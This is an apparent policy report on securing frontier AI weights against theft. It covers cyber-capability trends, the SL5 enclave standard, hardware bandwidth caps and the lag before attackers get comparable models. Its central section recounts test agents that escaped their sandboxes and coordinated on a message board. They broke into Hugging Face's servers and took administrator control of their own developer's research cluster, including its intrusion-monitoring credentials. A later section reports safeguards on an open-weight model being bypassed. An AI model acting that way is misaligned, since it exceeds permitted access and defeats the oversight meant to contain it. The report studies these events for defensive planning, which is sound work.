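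In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any one model changes the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

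In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, every time, so the test was too easy to measure its limit. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or about five doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that should have taken almost two years, but it took about seven months. The exact pace is uncertain because six tasks are a small sample and AISI has few timings of real experts for most of them. But AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes every model look weaker than it is.

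AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated company networks for models to attack. On a range where a complete attack takes 32 steps, AISI found that the average number of steps completed on the same computing budget rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts. AISI had already tested an earlier version of that model, so a rule that required reviews only for new models would not have covered the updated one.

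AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps on Zero Energy, a much harder network with no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

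Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker in RAND's lowest class, an amateur with $1,000 to spend, could pay for five such runs.

That amateur couldn't have bought the same model, though, because AISI tested it with its safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Well-built software can still resist attack. Irregular tests models on real products without planting flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited multiple zero-days but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest.

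### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence about networks in real use comes from an accident in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test called ExploitGym. The test has 898 tasks and measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents on isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do.

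The tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. To find the answers, agents got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them, and broke into its systems. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the attack required at least three previously unknown flaws across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The agents also used login credentials left exposed online.

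According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 10 and 13 July, gained the equivalent of an administrator's control over one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, cooperated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them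 took part in the attack.

The events inside OpenAI are more relevant to the theft of weights. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in the company's research cloud. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the software that monitors the network for intruders. The agents were trying to pass a test, not steal weights, but a thief would want much the same access.

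### What OpenAI missed

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's network led to an investigation, and on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

OpenAI's report lists several earlier signals:

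| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Testing went on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software server, and staff found that agents had administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
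| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | No effective response until after the alert of 19 July |

OpenAI's tools therefore worked at least twice before the break-in. Both times, staff saw part of the problem, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise what the message board meant. A better description of the attacker might have helped, since staff who expect hostile agents are less likely to dismiss their behaviour as a quirk of the test.

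OpenAI says that its new monitoring, which reads the reasoning that models write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is easier to design monitoring that catches a past attack than monitoring that catches a future one.

### An attacker that nobody sent

The agents in July don't fit RAND's classes, because they had no human members or sponsor and OpenAI was paying for their computers. RAND assumes that an insider has few resources, but an AI insider can have an employee's access and help from hundreds of other agents.

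Counting each agent as a person doesn't solve this, because many of the agents only repeated steps that others had already worked out. Seven hundred agents working for three days would count as 2,100 person-days, about twice the labour of a ten-person gang over five months, but that total is a poor measure of how strong the attack was.

Definitions based on AI also fit this case poorly. A test team using the best open-weight model, or the best model on sale, would have been weaker than the agents. A team using GPT-5.6 without safeguards would have had only one of the two models. Only the developer's strongest unreleased model covers both. The lag L, the delay before attackers get comparable AI, was negative because the attacker was ahead of anything the public could use. A licence that applies when a company releases a model would also have taken effect too late, or never.

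OpenAI calls the episode an outlier and blames it on impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew in other agents. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. On this view, the remedy is better training and tests, and there is no need to add AI to the list of attackers.

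Better training would help, but it doesn't remove the need for containment. Developers have to test dangerous models with the safeguards off to find out what the safeguards prevent. Companies also run models an enormous number of times. If one run in 100 led to an attack and training cut that to one in 10,000, a million runs would still produce about 100 attacks.

Epoch AI argues that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should have surprised nobody, because several benchmarks had already shown it. It was harder to foresee that they would attempt one. A reference adversary should therefore probably include an attacker with the abilities of the developer's best model and the access that model normally has. The developer would then need to predict what a misbehaving model could do, but not its motive.

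### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues are developing a standard for RAND's SL5 through the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The first draft appeared in spring 2026, with contributions from security staff at frontier companies. Defenses that meet the standard have to stop OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The standard is meant mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth stealing even if it never sold them.

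The draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, such as buildings, specialised hardware and vetted staff. A company can rewrite a filter in a week, but it can't easily add radio shielding to a finished data centre. AI chips are an even clearer example, because their makers have to design in the security features before manufacture. Current commercial chips don't fully meet the draft's requirements, and their makers don't claim to protect against physical attack.

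The design centres on weight enclaves, isolated areas that hold the weights and run only approved software. Each enclave fits inside a single building. A larger research network surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to the outside world. AI models can run experiments on this network, but only in confined environments and never inside an enclave.

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, the situation SL5 is mainly meant for. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force itself considers it likely that, without a change of course, automated AI research will arrive before SL5.

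The draft also describes misaligned AI, meaning models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as "a distinct form of insider threat". It contains no measures specific to this threat yet, on the grounds that defences against states also address much of it.

The July break-in, which happened after the draft was written, supports this only in part. On a network with no outside connection, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, and an enclave would have been one more barrier between them and any weights. But much of the draft's protection against human insiders consists of background checks, interviews and contracts, which offer no protection against a model. The research network would also still contain many agents using shared services, the conditions in which OpenAI's agents started to cooperate. A later version should probably specify what agents may share and who has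 to stop a test when agents break the rules.

### Years to build, months to improve

Suppose the length of hacking task that AI can handle keeps doubling at one of the rates that researchers have estimated. While a developer prepares its defences, that length would grow by the following factors:

| What the developer is doing | Time needed | Doubling every 8 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 4.7 months |
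|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on SL5 at a site that is ready for it | 6 months | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| A one-year security project | 12 months | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Getting ready for SL5, from March 2026 to the end of 2028 | 33 months | 17 | 55 | 130 |

An attacker whose AI can handle tasks 130 times as long isn't 130 times as likely to succeed, and nobody knows whether the trend will last. AISI's longest task takes an expert only 12 hours, so the bottom row is far beyond anything AISI has measured. Still, it would be unwise to choose the software for a 2028 data centre based on what attackers could do in 2026.

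The table supports the task force's decision to start with construction. If the buildings and chips are ready, the developer can leave its choice of software until the last six months, during which attackers' AI may improve by a factor of about two. If it hasn't started building, it has to guess almost three years ahead what attackers will be able to do.

### The public record of stolen weights

The best-known losses of model weights were leaks by people who already had legitimate copies. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Neither case involved an outsider breaking in and copying a leading closed model.

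A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the intruder had taken details from employees' discussions of AI designs but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public.

This record is weak evidence that weights are safe. If developers noticed half of all thefts and disclosed half of those, three out of four thefts would stay secret. After two thefts, there would be a 56 per cent chance that the public had heard of neither. The true rates of detection and disclosure could easily be lower. In July, Hugging Face noticed an intrusion into its own systems and announced it, which helped OpenAI work out what its agents had done. A developer that lost its weights might get no such help, because copying a file does no visible damage.

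### Finding flaws first

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no known mass attacks.

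This was a narrow success for the defenders. It also shows how soon the first working attack follows a fix, and a developer of frontier models has to install every important fix before then. OpenAI didn't always manage this. One of the flaws its agents used on 19 July was already public, but the machine they were on was still vulnerable to it.

Faster patching helps less against theft than against jailbreaks, because a thief needs to succeed only once. In an invented example, a developer's network has 20 serious flaws a year, one at a time, and each stays open for five days, making 100 open days in total. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting in on each open day, the chance of at least one break-in that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Patching within a day cuts the total to 20 open days and the chance to 18 per cent. If better AI then raises the attacker's daily chance to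 5 per cent, the yearly chance rises again to 64 per cent.

Formal verification offers a way out of this race. Someone states a property that a program should have, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and writes a mathematical proof that a computer can check step by step. If the proof is correct, no attacker can violate that property within the stated conditions, however capable their AI is. The difficulty has always been the labour. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

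AI has made formal verification much cheaper. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

The proofs are narrower than that number suggests. One of them shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, but only if the programs do one thing at a time and their input stays below a set size. A proof also covers only the property that someone thought to state. It would not have stopped agents from using credentials that people had left online, nor would it have led staff to halt the test in June. Verification is probably most valuable for the few programs that stand directly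 between an attacker and the weights. An enclave that runs little software is a good place to start because there is less to prove.

### Limits that don't depend on skill

The strongest protection in the SL5 draft is a cap on how fast data can leave an enclave, enforced by hardware. Weights are very large files, and the shortest time in which anyone can copy them out over the network is

T = W / B,

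where W is the size of the weights and B is the most data the connection can carry each second. The thief's skill doesn't appear in the formula.

A thief could copy a model with two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second. Capping the connection at one megabit a second would increase that to 185 days, even if the thief fully controlled every computer in the enclave. The enclave could still send out roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough to keep hundreds of AI researchers busy.

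Software defences weaken differently, because an attacker's chances of getting through each layer multiply. RAND asks for eight independent layers of security at SL5. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance at each layer has a one in 100 million chance of getting through all eight. If AI raises the chance at each layer to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to 17 per cent. A real attacker would do even better, since a method that defeats one layer may help against the next.

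A skilled thief can still get around the cap a little by compressing the weights. At a quarter of their original size, they would take only 46 days to steal. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet through the internal software server on 26 May, and the alert came 54 days later, on 19 July. A company that took that long to notice a theft would have lost the compressed weights. The cap gives staff time to notice the theft, so a developer should set it according to how long they might take, with plenty of margin.

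The method has other weaknesses:

- It works badly for a model with many customers. A data centre that sends out ten million tokens a second needs a connection that could carry the whole two terabytes in about 14 hours. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers will need other controls if the weights aren't much larger than the outputs.
- It doesn't protect know-how. A 50-page description of a new training method would get through the one-megabit cap in about a second.
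- It makes training across several sites difficult and perhaps infeasible, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives. Somebody can steal a drive, so the company also needs guards and trustworthy staff.

Some developers have started to limit outgoing data. Anthropic announced preliminary limits in May 2025, when it first applied its ASL-3 standard. Software-enforced limits are easier to introduce, but an attacker who takes over the software can remove them. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from what happened in July and is adding controls to stop compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

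### Trying to steal dummy weights

A developer could test all this by filling an enclave with random numbers, in files the size of a real model, and having attackers try to steal them. Some attackers would start outside the company's network, and others would be AI agents that start inside it, as in July. All of them would use the strongest model available with its safeguards off. Defenders would be watching for attacks, unlike in AISI's ranges, which had no active defenders as of July 2026. The tests should take place in a building with no outside connection, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test much like this one.

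Half of the attempts would face a hardware cap. The researchers would record whether the attackers reached the files and how much they copied before the defenders stopped them.

If n independent attempts all fail, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one attack in 100 succeeds, they would need 300 failures in a row. At the median price of a Zero Energy run, 300 attempts would cost about $50,000 in model use, a small fraction of the cost of the enclave. But attempts by the same model aren't fully independent, because a model that overlooks a flaw once may overlook it every time. The researchers should therefore use several models from different companies, and hire people to test the guards and the staff.

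They would also need better information about real thefts. Governments could require developers to report suspected thefts of weights in confidence, including those they can't confirm, and could publish only the yearly total.

The researchers should repeat the test with each new generation of models while keeping the defences the same. If the attackers fail with or without the cap, good software is enough for now, and the most expensive construction can wait. If they reach the files more often each year but the cap still stops them from copying much, developers should put their most capable models in enclaves as soon as they can build them. If the attackers get past the cap, even the best-protected data centre would not be safe for a model that a state badly wants.

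## How soon do attackers get AI as capable as the regulated model?

Most attackers don't have the best AI as soon as a developer finishes it. The delay determines how long a description of the attacker stays accurate and how much time defenders have to repair their systems before attackers catch up. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on sale in general ability, and six to seven months behind in hacking. Attackers who buy access to closed models from illegal resellers wait very little, but they still face those models' safeguards.

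### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's test score and look back for the first closed model that scored as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, almost twice Kimi's lag. On this measure, a law that stopped only American companies from publishing weights would not have weakened the best model that attackers could download. Epoch AI, using its own general index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

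Epoch AI also has an index that covers only hacking. In October, Lee and Barry used it to assess GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 165 for April's Claude Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models by October. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

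The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its estimate of four to seven months on two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks that each need a specific skill, and on the simulated network with the 32-step attack. Open-weight models were further behind on the long attack. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks and can't tell whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

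AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in April. GLM-5.3 soon came close to repeating it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could, and that defenders' head start was over. Using simple methods, they got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are also close.

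| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days when the weights came out; 93 days on 3 December |
| Hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months in October |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| A 32-step network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
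| Building complete exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 5 months |

Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve quickly. GLM-5.2 came out in June, only four months after the closed model it matched on short tasks, but closed models had jumped in ability in April. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, accordingly judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

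### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because researchers measure it at different times. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at its release, which Moonshot had planned for the end of July. If nothing better had appeared before 4 November, the lag would have grown to about 190 days and then dropped to 64 that day. Epoch AI took its hacking measurement in mid-October, about a month after CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3, so the lag when GLM-5.3 came out was probably closer to five or six months, in line with Anthropic's figure.

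The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Companies can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do against an unfamiliar target. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that any fixed set of benchmarks mismeasures the gap over time. For example, a test can no longer show a difference between open and closed models once both get almost everything right.

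A regulator should use different lags for different routes to a frontier model, because the routes require different skills. For jailbreaks, the general lag of about three months is probably the safer choice, since Panfilov and colleagues found that success depended more on knowledge of social science than of mathematics. For break-ins and weight theft, the hacking lag is more relevant, and the result for long attacks is probably more relevant than the result for short tasks.

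### What an older model can already do

A six-month lag only holds attackers back if a six-month-old model is too weak for the job. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and $1,000 is the whole budget of an amateur attacker (OC1) on RAND's scale. GLM-5.3 was already well behind the best closed models.

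Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker with $1,000 could make 11 attempts with Opus 4.5, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. Extra attempts help if a model fails at random, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

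Some attackers have to wait longer than these estimates suggest, because the largest open-weight models need expensive servers. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year. An amateur who uses only a home computer could therefore be several months behind a gang that rents servers.

### Buying access to a closed model

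A criminal who wants the newest model can try to rent it under someone else's name. The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation (September 2026) describes a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that sell access to American models in places where their developers don't offer it and make users harder to trace. The advisory is about AI companies, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found hackers using illegal resellers as well.

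For these buyers the lag is close to zero, but unlike users of an open-weight model, they can't remove the model's refusals by training it further, and the developer's filters still check their requests. Resale mainly weakens safeguards that depend on knowing the customer. If many people share an account, the developer can't easily see what any one of them is doing, and a ban removes the reseller's account without identifying the attacker. Resold access therefore helps most with work that appears harmless, since attackers still need a jailbreak or an open-weight model for requests that the filters block.

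### What distillation copies

A developer that is behind can also catch up through distillation, which companies now commonly use to produce training data from a stronger model's answers. Toner (2026) said in Senate testimony that people largely accept this practice when researchers aren't trying to build a competing product.

A thief who steals a model's weights gets the entire model at once, including abilities that nobody has thought to ask about. A company that distils the model gets only a sample of its behaviour, and still needs its own model, computers and time for training. The result will probably be good at whatever the company's questions covered and less reliable elsewhere. In April, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S.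 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the copies do better on public tests than on private ones, they may not match the American models as closely as they appear to.

If a model refuses to write exploits, its answers contain no exploits for another model to learn from. But a model trained on those answers can still learn to program, plan and correct its own mistakes, all of which help with hacking.

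Distillation is easier to detect than copying a file because it takes many requests. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude to extract its reasoning and its ability to work as an agent, as Just Security recounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have stood out. By October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

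The defences against weight theft don't help much here. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens. A connection capped at one megabit a second, slow enough to delay the theft of weights by months, could carry all that text in about 12 days. A developer that sells its model's answers has to rely on limiting who gets them and how many they get.

It is unclear how much distillation shortens the lag. The three American agencies say it is "the core" of Chinese companies' strategy and makes development significantly faster and cheaper. They name six companies, including Moonshot and Z.ai. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). EconoTimes notes that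 the disclosures don't measure distillation's overall role.

The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, considers Kimi K3.1 Pro a counterexample to the idea that Chinese progress depends on distillation, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against it. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's earlier gains to its own design changes. The timing is evidence against complete dependence on distillation, but it doesn't show that distillation contributed little. Moonshot could still have used answers it collected earlier, and nobody outside the company knows how many requests got past the new defences.

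### What makes attackers wait longer

The publisher of an open-weight model can remove some of its dangerous knowledge before release. Moonshot took cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This doubled the model's failure rate but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, which scored 33 per cent. If that improvement came steadily over the roughly three months between their releases, the filtering set attackers back by only about two weeks. Attackers might shorten this delay by training the model on the missing material.

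A publisher can also delay releasing a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it worked on safety, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's researchers later got past the safeguards easily, so the delay itself may have protected people more than the safety work did. Moonshot planned a shorter delay. It started selling Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so paying customers had the model up to 12 days before anyone could download it.

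Developers of closed models have the most control over the lag, because nobody can distil or resell a model they keep internal. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Attackers can still steal an internal model, and the July break-in at Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

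Withheld models also make the published estimates of the lag too low. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and an open-weight model matches it in September. Attackers have waited eight months, but Raschka's method would give a lag of two months because it counts from the public release. If the developer never released the model, the best public score would stop rising and open-weight models would seem to catch up, even if they were improving no faster than before. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

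### A licence granted in January

Suppose a regulator licenses a model on 1 January, after testers using the best open-weight model of that month have failed to break its defences. The next review is a year later. Attackers get AI as good as the licensed model after L months, so if reviews are R months apart, they have equal or better AI for

R − L

months before the next one. With a lag of three months, they catch up on 1 April and have the advantage for nine months. With a lag of seven months, they catch up on 1 August and have it for five.

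The developer may also have an unreleased model that is m months ahead of the licensed one. If the developer uses that model in January to find and fix its own weaknesses, attackers need another m months to get AI as good as the developer's. The table uses m = 3.

| | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers match the licensed model on | 1 April | 1 August |
| Months before the review with AI at least as good as the licensed model | 9 | 5 |
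| Months with AI at least as good as the defender's, if the developer uses its stronger model only in January | 6 | 2 |
| The same, if the developer keeps its defensive model three months ahead of the best on sale all year | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row apply only to defences that the developer keeps updating, such as filters and network security. The refusals trained into the licensed model stay as they were in January unless the developer retrains it.

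On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate of about 2 points a month, a three-month lag would make the testers' model in January 6 points weaker than the licensed one. A year later, attackers would have AI 18 points stronger than the licensed model.

These results depend on several assumptions:

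- **The licensed model is the best on sale in January.** If it were already four months behind the best, and the lag were three months, attackers would have better AI from the first day.
- **AI improves steadily and the lag stays the same.** In practice open-weight models arrive in jumps, so attackers could catch up some weeks earlier or later.
- **Attackers use only open-weight models.** With resold access to a newer closed model, they could have the advantage for almost the whole year in any task that its safeguards allow.
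- **Equal AI is the point at which to worry.** Some defences will withstand an equally capable attacker, and others will fail against a weaker one.

More frequent reviews help only if the developer can act on them in time. Under the condition given earlier, a developer can test against a model that already exists if the review interval R plus the time to build new defences is no more than the lag L plus the internal model's lead m. If building takes three months and the lag is three months, no review schedule is frequent enough without a stronger internal model. With an internal model three months ahead, reviews every three months would be enough. If the lag were seven months and building still took three, the developer would need reviews every four months, or every seven with the stronger model.

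### Dating the spread of each ability

Better estimates would need separate private tests for finding jailbreaks, writing exploits and completing a long attack. For each ability, researchers should record four dates: when a developer's internal model first passed the test, when a closed model that could pass it first went on sale, when an open-weight model first passed it, and when investigators first found criminals using a model that could pass it. Developers would have to report the first date to a regulator in confidence. Criminals may adopt new tools quickly, since they were using the attack program Artex within about a month of its publication.

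One or two releases are too few to establish the average lag. The five open-weight models for which Raschka gives figures were between 64 and 175 days behind when their weights came out, and the standard deviation of those lags was about 46 days. With that much variation, researchers would need about 20 releases to estimate the average to within three weeks, and the average could change before that many came out.

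To measure what distillation adds, a developer could train two copies of the same base model, one of them with answers from its best model, and compare them on private tests that include hacking tasks the answers never covered. Repeating this with different numbers of answers would show how many months of progress a campaign of 16 million exchanges could save. Researchers could also measure how much it costs to restore the hacking skill that Moonshot filtered out.

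The most urgent measurement, and one of the cheapest, is a monthly test of the models that illegal resellers offer. Investigators could buy access and record the price, whether the model is the one advertised, and how many of a fixed set of dangerous requests it answers. If the model refuses nearly all the requests, a regulator can reasonably base its rules on how far open-weight models lag behind the regulated model. If it answers most of them, attackers are hardly behind at all, and developers should have to test their defences against the best model on sale.
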